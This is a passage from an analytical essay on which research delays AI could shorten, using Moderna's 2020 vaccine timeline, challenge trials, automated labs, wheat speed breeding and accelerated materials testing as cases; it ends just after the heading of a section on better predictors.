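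Nobody has shown that the bottlenecks are permanent, but a project speeds up greatly only if AI gets around every long wait on its critical path. If a project has ten such waits and AI has a 90% chance of getting around each, independently, the chance of getting around all ten is about 35%. Still, in most of the other cases only one or two waits would remain, and they might take just a few years instead of decades. The odds are also better for a goal with several possible solutions, because only one has to avoid the slow steps.

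Together, these writers name four main ways to avoid or shorten a wait: speed up the process, measure earlier, run more experiments at once, and simulate or reason from old data. For ageing, Amodei guesses that early measurement may matter most, and he hopes for markers that show within a short trial whether a drug works. He admits that scientists could double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years he forecasts and not yet know it.

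The time these routes save depends on how many rounds a project needs and how long each takes. Suppose a treatment takes three eight-year rounds of trials, or 24 years in total. People who make the waiting argument expect AI to leave the number and length of rounds roughly as they are. Amodei expects about three rounds of one year each, with many other treatments tested at the same time. On Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, a good enough AI could work out in advance most of what the first two rounds would have taught it, and might need only the last. Records of AI-designed drugs could show whether the number of rounds is falling. Whether a round can shrink from eight years to one depends on how much of that time is spent waiting for patients' bodies to respond, and how much goes on paperwork, recruitment and queues.

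## Which delays are nature's and which are institutions'

Most delays can be classified by asking how long the step would take if approvals were instant, money were unlimited and trained staff were always available. Any waiting that would remain is a nature-imposed delay, and the rest is an institution-imposed delay, caused by rules, queues, funding, staffing or coordination.

Most steps involve both kinds of delay. A mouse colony might take eight months to arrive partly because mice need time to breed and partly because the animal house has no free cages until spring. The test assumes that approval comes quickly, but not that every experiment deserves it, so a moral objection doesn't count as an institutional delay. A delay lengthens the project only if it lies on the critical path.

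The COVID-19 vaccines of 2020 are a good case to apply the test to, because governments and companies removed many of the usual institutional delays at once.

### One vaccine, step by step

Vaccine developers normally test a candidate in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, phase 2 compares doses and immune responses in several hundred people, and phase 3 follows many thousands to measure whether the vaccine prevents disease.

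The COVID-19 vaccine from the American company Moderna uses mRNA, a molecule that instructs cells to make a protein from the virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Chinese authorities released the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. According to Pharma's Almanac (2020), Moderna and US government scientists settled the vaccine's sequence two days later, and the company finished the first batch on 7 February, tested it and shipped it on 24 February. The first participants were injected on 16 March in phase 1, 29 May in phase 2 and 27 July in phase 3, according to a letter from Moderna to Senator Richard Durbin (Moderna, 2020). The company applied for emergency authorisation on 30 November, and reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finished their review on 18 December, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review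 Memorandum* (2020).

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days taken | Days left if approvals, money and staff were instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the vaccine's sequence | 11–13 January | 2 | 2 |
| Make, test and ship the first batch | 13 January–24 February | 42 | up to 42 |
| Prepare for the first injection | 24 February–16 March | 21 | 0 |
| Phase 1, until phase 2 begins | 16 March–29 May | 74 | 42 |
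| Phase 2, until phase 3 begins | 29 May–27 July | 59 | 0 |
| Phase 3, until the application | 27 July–30 November | 126 | 89 |
| FDA review | 30 November–18 December | 18 | 0 |
| Total | | 342 | about 175 |

The last column is a rough estimate. It keeps manufacturing at its actual length, although some of that time was probably handling and transport. Phase 1 takes six weeks, which covers the 28 days between the two doses and another two weeks for the immune response to build. Phase 3 takes the same 28 days plus the two months of follow-up that the FDA wanted. The estimate includes no separate time for phase 2 because phase 1 had already tried several doses, so it assumes that developers accept more risk.

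On these figures, natural waiting accounts for about half of an exceptionally fast project. The share would be far smaller for a vaccine like this in ordinary times. The statistician Witold Więcek writes in Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days* that phase 1 and 2 trials usually take many years, yet immune systems respond just as fast outside a pandemic.

The 342 days also leave out earlier work. A timeline from NIAID (2022), the US institute for infectious disease research, lists better fatty particles for carrying mRNA in 2015 and, in 2017, the first human tests of mRNA vaccines and a similar design against a related coronavirus. Moderna could choose a sequence in two days because scientists had already spent years learning which protein to copy and how to deliver the mRNA.

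### What overlapping the phases removed

Companies usually wait for the results of one phase before paying for the next, but Moderna applied to start phase 2 on 27 April, only six weeks after its first volunteer's first injection. The FDA allowed the trial on 12 May, according to the timeline of Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded Moderna. Permission took 15 days, and the company took another 17 to inject the trial's first participant.

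Phase 2 then enrolled 600 people in 40 days. *Safety and immunogenicity of SARS-CoV-2 variant mRNA vaccine boosters in healthy adults* gives 8 July as the end of enrolment. The main analysis used measurements from day 57, four weeks after the second dose, which the last participants reached on 2 September. Phase 3 had been running for 37 days by then, so Moderna would have lost at least five weeks by waiting for the full phase 2 results.

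Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech started human trials later than Moderna but finished earlier. According to Pfizer (2022), its permission for human trials began on 29 April 2020, six weeks after Moderna's first injection. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, a week before Moderna's reviewers finished. Więcek attributes the leading developers' speed partly to merging phases into single trials. Pfizer's doses were also three weeks apart, a week less than Moderna's. These differences make the two companies a poor controlled comparison, but their timelines suggest that the waits between phases weren't biological.

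Waiting for results saves money when candidates often fail. Więcek thinks it reasonable to assume that a vaccine has more than a 50% chance of failing at each stage. He cites a planned phase 3 trial of a tuberculosis vaccine that is expected to cost $550 million. If half of phase 2 trials fail, a company that starts such a trial before learning the phase 2 results wastes up to $275 million on average. In 2020, governments took on much of this risk. A month after the first injection of Moderna's vaccine, a US agency awarded the company up to $483 million.

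An AI system that predicted phase 2 results well enough could shorten these waits without anyone spending more. Halving the chance of failure would halve the expected cost of starting phase 3 early, so more companies would be willing to overlap their trials.

### Whether two months was possible

Amodei wrote in 2024 that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months and "arguably should have" taken about two. Nine months is roughly the time from Moderna's first injection to its authorisation for emergency use; full approval came only in January 2022. On his two-month timetable, the authorisation would have come in mid-May 2020.

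A trial that started at full size could have shown within 60 days that Moderna's vaccine worked. If all 30,000 participants had received their first dose on the first day, they would have received the second on day 28, and the trial would have started counting cases two weeks later, on day 42. By day 60 it would have had 18 days of useful data.

In the real trial, the company's first analysis used data up to 7 November. By then, half the participants had received their second dose at least seven weeks earlier and so had about five weeks or more of counted exposure. There were 95 cases, five of them in the vaccinated group. At that rate, 18 days would have produced about 50 cases. If three of those were in the vaccinated group, the estimated protection would be about 94%, and the lower limit of the plausible range would be about 80%. The FDA wanted an estimate of at least 50% and a lower limit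 above 30%.

But this would have meant injecting 15,000 people before anyone knew how a small group responded to the vaccine, and choosing a dose without phase 1 results. Moderna would also have needed some 30,000 doses in March, when it had made only its first clinical batch. If the company had spent six weeks on phase 1 first, the total would have been about 102 days, even with instant enrolment and review.

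Amodei's figure of two months therefore works for a large trial, but it is too short for all of human testing unless developers skip the small trials. His broader point still holds, because Moderna's human testing and review took 277 days, when about 131 would have been enough for a six-week phase 1 followed by a large trial with two months of follow-up.

CEPI, a foundation that pays for vaccine development, wants to get from a virus's sequence to an authorised vaccine in 100 days in the next pandemic. According to Asterisk, CEPI estimated that the 2020 system would take 250 to 300 days at best. A final trial with two doses four weeks apart and two months of follow-up needs 89 days by itself. Reaching 100 days would probably require a single dose, shorter follow-up, or evidence from similar vaccines that lets regulators judge protection by the immune response.

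### The length that regulators choose

Nature and institutions both determine the length of a follow-up period. Observing what happens two months after an injection takes at least two months, but regulators decided that two months was long enough to wait.

The FDA's reasons were partly biological. Harmful reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so most would appear within two months. The agency also wanted some evidence that protection wouldn't fade almost immediately, and it called two months the shortest period that could give any confidence of that.

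The exact rule was harder to justify. The FDA asked for a median follow-up of two months, so half of the participants had to be at least two months past their last dose. Więcek points out that the rule did not depend on a trial's size. A 30,000-person trial needed 15,000 people to reach two months, while a 60,000-person trial would have needed 30,000, even though 15,000 would have given regulators as much information as before. A company could even delay its own application by recruiting thousands of extra people late, because they would lower the median.

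Slow recruitment had the same effect. Follow-up stood at seven weeks in early November, so the typical participant must have had the first injection in late August, nearly four weeks after the trial opened. If everyone had joined on the first day, median follow-up would have reached two months around 24 October. The company's final analysis, which did meet the requirement, used data up to 21 November.

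Part of this delay was deliberate. Moderna told Senator Durbin that it had slowed enrolment to include enough people from minority groups. By 17 September, they made up about 28% of participants. A company with unlimited staff could have recruited in those communities sooner, so the delay is institutional by this test, but it improved the evidence about people at high risk.

### Deliberately infecting volunteers

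Phase 3 vaccine trials wait for participants to catch the disease naturally, so enrolling more people shortens that part of the wait, as it would in an osteoporosis trial. Rising infection rates also shorten it. Moderna's trial had 95 cases by 7 November and 196 by 21 November, though some of the increase came from more participants reaching the point at which their cases counted.

A human challenge trial removes this wait by deliberately exposing vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers to the virus. Więcek estimates that a trial with 100 to 200 volunteers could have shown within weeks whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked. He discloses in the article that he advises 1Day Sooner, an organisation that campaigns for such trials. The interval between doses and the immune response would still take their usual time.

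Making a strain of virus safe enough to give to volunteers might have taken months. Testing a vaccine on young, healthy volunteers also gives little evidence of how well it protects elderly people, whose immune systems respond less strongly. In 2020, some 40,000 people said they were willing to take part in such trials, and two of the main vaccine makers considered running them, but regulators showed no real willingness to approve a vaccine on the results.

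Estimates of the time challenge trials would have saved vary widely. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* puts it at about two months by comparing a two-month challenge trial with phase 3 trials that took four. This assumes that preparation was finished by July and that a larger safety trial ran alongside. But if the safety trial had to meet the FDA's follow-up rule, it would have lasted 89 days even with instant enrolment. A challenge trial that started on the same day as Moderna's phase 3 could have produced results in September, and Moderna would still have been waiting for safety data in October. Saving two months would also have required regulators to accept a shorter follow-up or the large safety trial to start earlier.

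Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that estimated challenge trials could save one to eight months. Saving eight months would have been impossible for Moderna's vaccine, because eight months before its authorisation was 18 April, 33 days after the first volunteer's first injection, when that person had barely had time for a second.

The case against COVID-19 challenge trials was partly ethical, because in early 2020 doctors had no approved treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill. Faster paperwork would not have answered that objection, but an effective treatment would have weakened it, and a milder strain of the virus might have too. Scientific progress can therefore sometimes make an experiment permissible.

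### Permission and publication in ordinary research

Outside emergencies, most early trials in the United States need permission from both the FDA and an ethics board. Teslo argues that this repeats work and recommends Australia's system, where an ethics committee reviews the science and safety of most early trials. The sponsor only has to notify the national regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. She reports that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones. That figure is plausible, but it is an impression from informal interviews with people in the industry.

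How much such a reform would speed up research depends on how long the trial lasts. If a small trial takes two months and getting started takes four, halving the start-up time would cut each round from six months to four, allowing three rounds a year instead of two. Saving the same two months would hardly matter for an osteoporosis trial that follows patients for five years. Faster permission helps most with the small early trials that teach researchers how a drug behaves in people. Teslo thinks these are also the trials AI drug designers most need data from.

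AI can already draft applications, choose trial sites and match patients to trials, but she expects this to save little time unless the rules change too. She cites the 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as a stand-in for fractures in osteoporosis trials. She blames scattered data, weak incentives and a slow, unclear approval process rather than a lack of science. This institutional delay prolonged a natural one, because every later trial still had to wait for fractures.

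Ethics approval and peer review are institutional by the test, since reviewers need only hours or days to read an application or a manuscript. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* describes ethics approval as the most human-centred step in research today. AI can prepare the documents and check for missing items, but this helps little if the application then waits three weeks for a committee to meet. The eight senior researchers interviewed for that paper doubted that AI would greatly speed up experiments, but thought it plausible that AI would greatly speed up writing, reviewing and publishing papers. All eight named the scientific community's adoption of new tools as a critical bottleneck.

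Peer review does not always delay the next step. Moderna announced early results from phase 1 on 18 May 2020 and published them on 14 July, 57 days later. The FDA had cleared phase 2 before the announcement, so the writing, reviewing and editing did not delay that trial. Another laboratory that needed the published details would have had to wait. Sharing a manuscript before review removes most of that wait, but readers then have to judge its reliability themselves.

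### Laboratories that run through the night

Robots can do much of the physical work in a laboratory and keep working when people go home. A week has 168 hours, so a robot that never stopped could do at most about 4.2 times as many short experiments in sequence as a person working 40 hours a week at the same speed. The robot may also handle each sample faster, and it can process many at once.

The same review of AI in biomedical research includes a chemistry system that did 688 experiments in eight days, 16 at a time. The researchers estimated that each experiment would take a person half a day, which makes the system about 40 times faster. The 43 batches took about four and a half hours each. If half a day means four working hours, the chemistry ran no faster than before, and the whole gain came from doing 16 experiments at once and working around the clock.

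Serial rounds gain only from running around the clock. A chemist who must see each result before choosing the next experiment could get through about five rounds in 24 hours instead of two in a working day.

Some laboratory delays come from coordination, and robots alone don't remove them. In a protein-engineering project that the review also describes, AI-guided testing took six months, including waits for shipments. The researchers thought better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation perhaps to one or two weeks. If they are right, more than nine-tenths of the six months was institutional delay.

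At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots in the A-Lab mix powders, bake them in ovens and measure the products, and an AI agent chooses the next experiments. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, the robots can't always recover, so a sleeping graduate student gets a message and can check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem from bed. An overnight jam that nobody notices until nine in the morning can waste as much time as the robots were meant to save.

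Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the laboratory, thinks speed changes how scientists work, because people who wait three months for an answer lose interest in the question. That gain would not show up in a timetable of experiments, since it comes from people asking better questions.

### What the delay buys

Speed can also cause mistakes. In the rush of 2020, AstraZeneca accidentally gave many trial participants a lower dose than planned. The A-Lab's best-known early paper, published in *Nature* in 2023, reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials in days. It later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new. Peer review before publication had not settled the matter, so a longer wait at the journal might not have helped. Other experts helped by checking the data, which took time that the robots could not save.

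The best defence of a delay is that it produces information. Moderna's two extra weeks of data in November barely changed the estimate of protection, from 94.5% to 94.1%. But the number of severe cases in the unvaccinated group rose from 11 to 30, with none yet confirmed in the vaccinated group, which made the evidence that the vaccine prevents severe disease much stronger. The FDA's 18-day review also produced information, because its staff independently checked the later safety data, including deaths and other serious events, and examined how the company made the vaccine.

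Waiting longer does not help with every risk. A trial that vaccinates 15,000 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 5,000, but only about a 14% chance for one that affects one in 100,000. If such a reaction occurs within days of an injection, following the same people for another year would not reveal it, but vaccinating more people could. Moderna's trial recorded three cases of a form of facial paralysis among vaccinated people and one in the placebo group, too few for the FDA to tell whether the vaccine had caused any of them.

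These benefits have to be weighed against the harm of waiting. More than 10,000 people a day were dying with COVID-19 in 2020, according to Więcek, although early vaccination would have saved only some of them. A regulator could keep much of the benefit with less delay by enrolling more people sooner, checking data as they arrive and continuing to monitor people after authorisation. AI could do much of the checking, but it could not have shown the FDA in October whether protection would last until December.

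## Can the process be run faster? Crops and materials

Researchers can shorten some natural waits by speeding up the process itself. Plant breeders grow crops under lamps for 22 hours a day, and engineers shake metal thousands of times a second or bake electronics in an oven. Both groups have done this long enough to know its limits. Wheat matures faster under lamps, but its yield there is a poor guide to its yield on a farm. Engineers can wear a part out quickly, but the result is useful only if the part fails as it would in normal use.

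### Six generations of wheat a year

A breeding cycle in wheat starts with a cross between two parent plants. The offspring differ genetically, and the seed from any one of them grows into mixed plants. The breeder therefore lets the plants fertilise themselves for several generations, until each family, or line, is uniform. The breeder then grows the lines in field plots and measures their yield, disease resistance and grain quality. The best lines become parents of the next cross, and the best of these may also become varieties that farmers can buy.

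According to Watson, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), the inbreeding stage takes four to six generations for most crops. A field often produces only one or two generations a year, so this stage alone can take two to six years. Their paper, *Speed breeding is a powerful tool to accelerate crop research and breeding*, describes a method that produces up to six generations a year of spring wheat, barley, chickpea and pea, compared with two or three in an ordinary glasshouse.

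The method uses long days to make these plants flower sooner. The researchers gave the plants 22 hours of light at 22 °C and two hours of darkness at 17 °C. Most of the wheat flowered 35 to 39 days after sowing, about half the time it took in an unlit glasshouse. They also cut the wheat two weeks after flowering, before the grain was ripe, and most of this seed grew after four days in the cold. Each generation therefore takes about 55 days, so six generations of inbreeding would take about a year instead of three to six.

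The same lighting is unlikely to work for maize or rice, which flower in response to short days. Winter wheat, the main type in northern Europe, also needs several weeks of cold before it will flower, so it gains less than spring wheat.

Some traits show up reliably under speed-breeding lamps. Watson, Ghosh and colleagues could tell dwarf wheat from tall wheat, and plants resistant to a fungal disease of the ear from susceptible ones. But they warn that results under the lamps for yield and for tolerance of stresses such as drought don't always match those in the field. Breeders therefore use speed breeding mainly to produce uniform lines quickly, and then test them outdoors at the usual pace.

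Speeding up only some generations limits the saving. *Simulations of rate of genetic gain in dry bean breeding programs* models a bean programme that takes eight generations, at one a year, to go from a cross to a finished variety. Speed breeding fits the first four generations into one year, but the last four still take a year each. The total falls from eight years to five, which is 1.6 times faster. This matches Amdahl's law for a process in which half the work goes four times faster and the other half is unchanged.

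### The breeder's equation

Breeders measure progress by how much better the average plant gets each year. The standard formula is

gain per year = *i* × *r* × *σ* / *L*

- *σ* is the standard deviation of the candidates' breeding values, meaning how much they differ in the genetic merit that they pass to their offspring.
- *i* is the selection intensity, or how far the chosen parents stand above the average candidate on whatever measure the breeder uses, in standard deviations.
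- *r* is the accuracy, which is the correlation between the merit that the breeder estimates and the true merit.
- *L* is the length of the cycle in years, from one set of parents to the next.

Cobb, Juma and colleagues (2019) argue in *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs* that *L* is the cheapest of the four to change. Keeping the best ten of 1,000 candidates instead of the best ten of 100 raises *i* from 1.75 to about 2.67, so ten times as much testing increases progress by only 52%.

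Accuracy also has diminishing returns. When breeders choose plants by their measured performance, *r* is the square root of heritability, the share of the measured variation that comes from genes a plant passes on. Raising heritability from 0.6 to 0.8 takes many more field sites and increases the gain per year by only 15%, while halving the cycle doubles it.

Cobb and colleagues simulated two rice breeding programmes. The conventional one tested 1,000 inbred lines with a heritability of 0.3 and took four years to complete a cycle. The fast one completed a cycle every year by choosing parents before they were fully inbred. It tested only 100 candidates per cycle, or 400 over four years, with a heritability of 0.2 because each candidate had less seed to sow. Yield rose by about 114 kilograms per hectare a year in the conventional programme and about 239 in the fast one. The fast programme still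 gained 172 when the researchers cut its heritability to 0.15.

Field experiments also suggest that shorter breeding cycles raise yield faster. Cobb and colleagues cite an oat programme with one-year cycles that raised yield by 5.4% a year, and another with three-year cycles that raised it by 1.28% a year. The two programmes used different plants and methods, so cycle length may not explain the whole difference.

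These gains come from choosing parents sooner. A plant can be a useful parent without being uniform or good enough to sell, so a breeder can cross the best plants every year and extract uniform lines for sale in parallel. The next cross then doesn't have to wait for the slow work of finishing a variety.

### Choosing parents by their DNA

Even the fast rice programme had to wait for a harvest before choosing parents. Genomic selection removes that wait. A breeder measures the yield of a few hundred or thousand plants in the field, reads their DNA at many positions, and fits a statistical model relating DNA to yield. The breeder can then use the model to estimate a new seedling's merit from its DNA alone, and cross the best seedlings as soon as they flower.

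The model is usually less accurate than a good field trial, and the breeder's equation shows how much accuracy a breeder can afford to lose. Take a crop in which *σ* is 400 kilograms per hectare, and a breeder who keeps the best ten of 100 candidates, so *i* is 1.75. Field testing with an accuracy of 0.7 and a four-year cycle gives

1.75 × 0.7 × 400 / 4 = about 120 kilograms per hectare a year.

Genomic selection with an accuracy of 0.4 and a one-year cycle gives

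1.75 × 0.4 × 400 / 1 = 280 kilograms per hectare a year.

The less accurate method is more than twice as fast, and it would remain faster at any accuracy above 0.175, a quarter of the field trial's.

The accuracy falls with each round of crossing, because the plants become less like the ones that the model learned from. If it dropped from 0.4 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 over four years, the total gain would be 700 kilograms, against 490 from the field programme, but the fourth year would add only 70 kilograms, less than the field programme's yearly average. The breeder needs new field measurements to restore the accuracy. These can be taken while crossing continues, but they always describe plants from at least one season earlier. Selection also reduces the variation that *σ* measures, which the example holds constant.

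Cobb and colleagues wrote in 2019 that skipping field tests between crosses gives the shortest breeding cycles but needs very large and expensive sets of measured plants. They thought it was unlikely to be feasible in many crops for some years.

Genomic selection saves the most years in trees. *Genomic selection for growth characteristics in Korean red pine* assumes a breeding cycle of 30 years if breeders choose trees by their own growth, and 45 years if they first test the trees' offspring. Genomic selection cuts the cycle to 15 years. Given equal variation and selection intensity, it beats choosing by growth if it is at least half as accurate. The remaining 15 years are the time a red pine needs to reproduce, which a better model can't shorten.

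### Why variety trials take several years

Crossing plants faster doesn't show which variety a farmer should buy, because a variety that does best in a wet summer may do poorly in a dry one. Statisticians call such a change in ranking a genotype-by-year interaction. Laidig, Piepho and colleagues (2016), in *Breeding progress, environmental variation and correlation of winter wheat yield and quality*, analysed 32 years of official German trials and split the variation in yield among variety, place, year and their interactions. After removing long-term trends, they found that differences between varieties made up only 9% of the variation, while place, year and their combination made up 76%.

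Most of that 76% doesn't matter for choosing a variety. If a drought cuts every variety's yield in a trial by a tonne per hectare, the ranking stays the same. The remaining 15% can change the ranking, because it includes differences in how varieties respond to places and seasons, plus measurement error.

If a breeder averages a variety's results over *y* years with *s* sites in each year, the variance of the error in that average is

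*V*(variety × year) / *y* + *V*(variety × site) / *s* + *V*(the rest) / (*y* × *s*)

Adding sites shrinks the last two terms but leaves the variety-by-year term untouched.

How much this matters depends on the size of the variety-by-year term, which varies between crops and countries. For winter rice, *50 years of rice breeding in Bangladesh* gives a variance of 0.115 between varieties, 0.018 for variety-by-year, 0.042 for variety-by-site, and 0.346 for the rest, including plot error. The table shows the accuracy of different trial plans calculated from these figures, and again with a variety-by-year term four times as large.

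| Trial plan | Accuracy with the Bangladesh figures | Accuracy with four times the variety-by-year term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year, 10 sites | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 1 year, 30 sites | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 1 year, unlimited sites | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 3 years, 10 sites a year | 0.92 | 0.86 |

In Bangladesh, a sufficiently well-funded programme could replace three years of winter rice trials with one year of trials at very many sites. With the larger term, no number of sites in one year matches ten sites over three years. Breeders can therefore measure whether money can replace years in crop testing, and the answer differs between crops. The Bangladesh figures are averages over decades, so one unusual season could mislead a breeder more than they suggest.

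Growing a crop in both hemispheres can give two harvests a year, and breeders use this to multiply seed and advance generations. It is less useful for final testing, since a field in Chile doesn't have the soils, diseases or weather that wheat grown in Germany will face.

### Five years to a recommendation in Germany

A new wheat variety normally needs approval from the Bundessortenamt, the federal plant variety office, or from its counterpart in another EU country before a company can sell it in Germany. The German office requires new varieties to be clearly better than those already on its list. It arranges trials at about 14 sites a year for each crop species and decides after two years, or three for some species. It approves about 20% of the roughly 900 agricultural varieties companies submit each year.

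Winter wheat is one of the slower cases. According to Laidig and colleagues, statutory trials last three years and use up to 30 sites, with more than 100 candidates entering each year. The federal states then usually test the approved varieties for another two years before recommending them to farmers. The state farm service in Hesse (LLH) still described the same sequence in April 2026, in its guide to that year's trials (LLH 2026). LLH's *Winterweizen LSV 2025* (2025) explains that three years of state trials allow a reliable assessment of a variety's yield, while two years show only a tendency, though this can be enough to suggest that farmers try it.

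Regulators chose the number of seasons, as the FDA chose two months of follow-up for vaccines, but they can't shorten a season.

At the present pace of breeding, farmers lose little yield by waiting for new varieties to be tested. Laidig and colleagues estimate that better varieties raised German winter wheat yields in trials by about 0.65% of the 1983 level a year, so three years of testing leave farmers with seed about 2% behind the newest candidates. If breeders improved yields four times as fast, the gap would be nearly 8%. Speeding up the rest of the work would therefore strengthen the case for shorter trials, even if nobody found a better way to run them.

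The gains from faster breeding would still reach farmers. Official testing adds a fixed delay to each variety, but breeders don't have to wait for it before making the next cross. If final testing takes five years, a 20-year programme has 15 years for breeding, which is enough for 15 one-year cycles but only three complete four-year cycles.

Some faults in crop varieties take longer to appear than any official trial lasts. *Genetic and non-genetic long-term trends of 12 different crops* compares German wheat plots that received fungicide with plots that didn't. The yield gap widened by about 0.29 decitonnes (29 kilograms) per hectare for each year of a variety's age. Fungi evolve to overcome a variety's resistance, and they get more chances to do so once farmers plant it widely. Three more years on small plots wouldn't reproduce that exposure. The researchers could see the decline because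 Germany keeps some older varieties in its trials as standards.

### A billion load cycles

A load far too small to break a piece of metal when applied once can break it if repeated often enough. In this process, called fatigue, a tiny crack starts at a flaw and grows a little with each cycle until the part snaps. An engine part that goes through 50 cycles a second reaches a billion cycles after about 5,600 hours of running, so its designer needs to know whether the metal will survive that many.

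The testing time depends on how fast a machine can repeat the load.

| Frequency | Time for a billion cycles |
|---|---|
| 20 cycles a second (20 Hz) | 1.6 years |
| 100 Hz | 116 days |
| 20,000 Hz (20 kHz) | 14 hours |

For a long time engineers stopped most tests at about ten million cycles, which takes under six days at 20 Hz. They assumed that a steel that survived that many would survive indefinitely. Longer tests then showed that some strong steels break after hundreds of millions of cycles, often because a crack starts at an impurity inside the metal rather than at the surface. Ultrasonic machines, which vibrate a specimen at about 20 kHz, made such tests practical for ordinary laboratories.

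The speed changes the experiment in several ways. One is that bending metal 20,000 times a second heats it, and hot metal may be weaker. Engineers deal with this by blowing cold air on the specimen or running the machine in short bursts. If the machine rests for three seconds out of every four, the 14-hour test takes 2.3 days, which is still much faster than a conventional test.

Other distortions are harder to remove. Many softer steels resist fast deformation more than slow deformation, so they can look tougher at 20 kHz than they are in use. Ultrasonic specimens also tend to have only a small region under high stress, and a small region is less likely to contain a large flaw.

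Corrosion is the clearest problem. Waves hit the leg of an offshore platform about once every ten seconds, or roughly 63 million times in 20 years. A test machine running at 20 Hz can apply that many loads in about 37 days. But sea water corrodes the metal at the tip of a crack while the crack is open, and in the faster test it has one two-hundredth as much time to do so in each cycle. The steel could pass the test and still fail in the sea. In dry air, where chemistry matters less, the faster test may be fine.

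### Ten years in an oven

Heat speeds up many of the chemical changes that ruin electronics, plastics and glues. The Arrhenius equation describes by how much. If a process needs a certain amount of energy to get going, called the activation energy *E*, then moving from a normal temperature *T*₁ to a test temperature *T*₂ speeds it up by

acceleration factor = exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273.15.

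A manufacturer wants to show that a component will last ten years at 25 °C, and tests it at 85 °C. If the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts (eV), the component ages about 96 times faster at the higher temperature, so 38 days in the oven are equivalent to ten years of use.

The weak point is the activation energy. If the true value is 0.5 eV, the acceleration factor is only 26, and 38 days in the oven represent about 2.7 years of use instead of the intended ten. The oven test would not reveal the error, which lies entirely in converting the result back to room temperature.

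An engineer can measure the activation energy by testing at several temperatures and comparing the failure rates. Between 65 °C and 85 °C, failures speed up 3.8 times if the energy is 0.7 eV and 2.6 times if it is 0.5 eV. Telling these two energies apart takes many failures at both temperatures, which needs components and oven space but not much calendar time, since the tests can run together.

A cooler test takes longer, but an error in the assumed activation energy affects it less. At 45 °C, a test meant to represent ten years of use would take 1.8 years, assuming 0.7 eV. If the true value were 0.5 eV, the test would still represent about six years.

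### When heat causes a different failure

The calculation above assumes that one process causes the failures at every temperature, but a component may have two. Suppose the first has an activation energy of 1.0 eV and would destroy the component after 30 days at 85 °C, while the second has an activation energy of 0.4 eV and would take 300 days. The oven test would reveal only the first process, whose 30 days convert to about 56 years at 25 °C. The second process speeds up much less with heat, so its 300 days convert to only about 11 years. At 25 °C, the component would therefore fail after about 11 years instead of the 56 predicted from the test.

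Accelerated tests also sometimes lead manufacturers to reject good products. A plastic that softens at 70 °C may sag in an 85 °C oven and fail a test that it would have passed at room temperature.

Engineers look for a change of mechanism by cutting open the failed parts to see whether they broke in the same way as parts returned by customers. They also test at three or more temperatures and check whether a plot of the logarithm of lifetime against 1/*T* is a straight line. A bend suggests that another process has taken over. Both checks can miss the process that matters in normal use, because it may not have caused any failures in the laboratory yet.

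Small acceleration factors make this kind of surprise less likely. Operators of nuclear power stations place samples of the reactor vessel's steel closer to the fuel than the vessel wall is, so that neutrons damage the samples sooner. If a sample gets neutrons at twice the wall's rate, its condition after ten years is roughly what the wall's will be after 20. The sample sits in the same reactor as the wall, at nearly the same temperature.

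### Creep and a steel that looked too strong

Metal that is hot enough slowly stretches under a steady load and eventually breaks. This process, called creep, limits the life of steam pipes in power stations and blades in jet engines. Designers of steam pipes commonly want to know the stress that would break a steel after 100,000 hours (11.4 years). Many stations run for far longer, so designers would prefer figures for 200,000 hours or more.

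They usually test at higher temperatures and convert the results with the Larson-Miller parameter:

*P* = *T* × (*C* + log₁₀ *t*)

*T* is the temperature in kelvin, *t* is the time to breaking in hours, and *C* is a constant, often about 20 for steels. The formula comes from the same reasoning as the Arrhenius equation. If the time to breaking is *A* × exp(*Q*/*RT*), where *Q* is an activation energy and *R* is the gas constant, then taking logarithms and rearranging gives a *P* that depends only on *Q*. Larson and Miller assumed that *Q* depends on the stress but *A* does not. Each stress then has a single value of *P*, whether the test is short and hot or long and cool.

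For example, a pipe that would last 100,000 hours under a given stress at 600 °C has a *P* of about 21,800. At 650 °C the same stress should break it after about 4,400 hours, so a six-month test can replace one that would take 11 years.

The predicted life is sensitive to *C*. If the specimen breaks after those 4,400 hours and the engineer uses a *C* of 15 instead of 20, the prediction for 600 °C drops from 100,000 hours to about 52,000. With 25, it rises to about 193,000. Engineers fit *C* to tests at several temperatures, but they rely mostly on short tests to predict a long life.

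Grade 92 steel, which contains 9% chromium and some tungsten, shows how shorter tests can overestimate a material's long-term strength. Engineers developed it for power station pipes at about 600 °C. Early estimates, based on shorter tests, put the stress that would break it in 100,000 hours at about 130 megapascals. By 2005, as longer tests finished, European specialists had lowered the figure to about 113. The drop was 13%, but creep life falls very steeply as stress rises. If life is inversely proportional to the eighth power of stress, a pipe designed to the old figure would break after about a third of its intended 100,000 hours.

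The steel had changed while under test. Its strength comes from a fine internal structure with many tiny particles that stop the metal from flowing. Over tens of thousands of hours the structure coarsens, and tungsten that had been strengthening the metal collects in large particles that strengthen it much less. Specimens under high stress broke before this had gone far, so those tests measured the strength of steel that had changed little. Some related steels with more chromium did worse, because their useful particles dissolved and re-formed as large ones.

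More short tests would have made the estimate more precise without correcting it. Users of the steel learned the right value by waiting, and owners of stations already built to the old figure could inspect pipes more often or run them at a lower pressure.

### What a better predictor could save

AI can help here mainly by predicting the results of slow tests from those of fast ones. The breeder's equation and the creep figures show how useful that would be.

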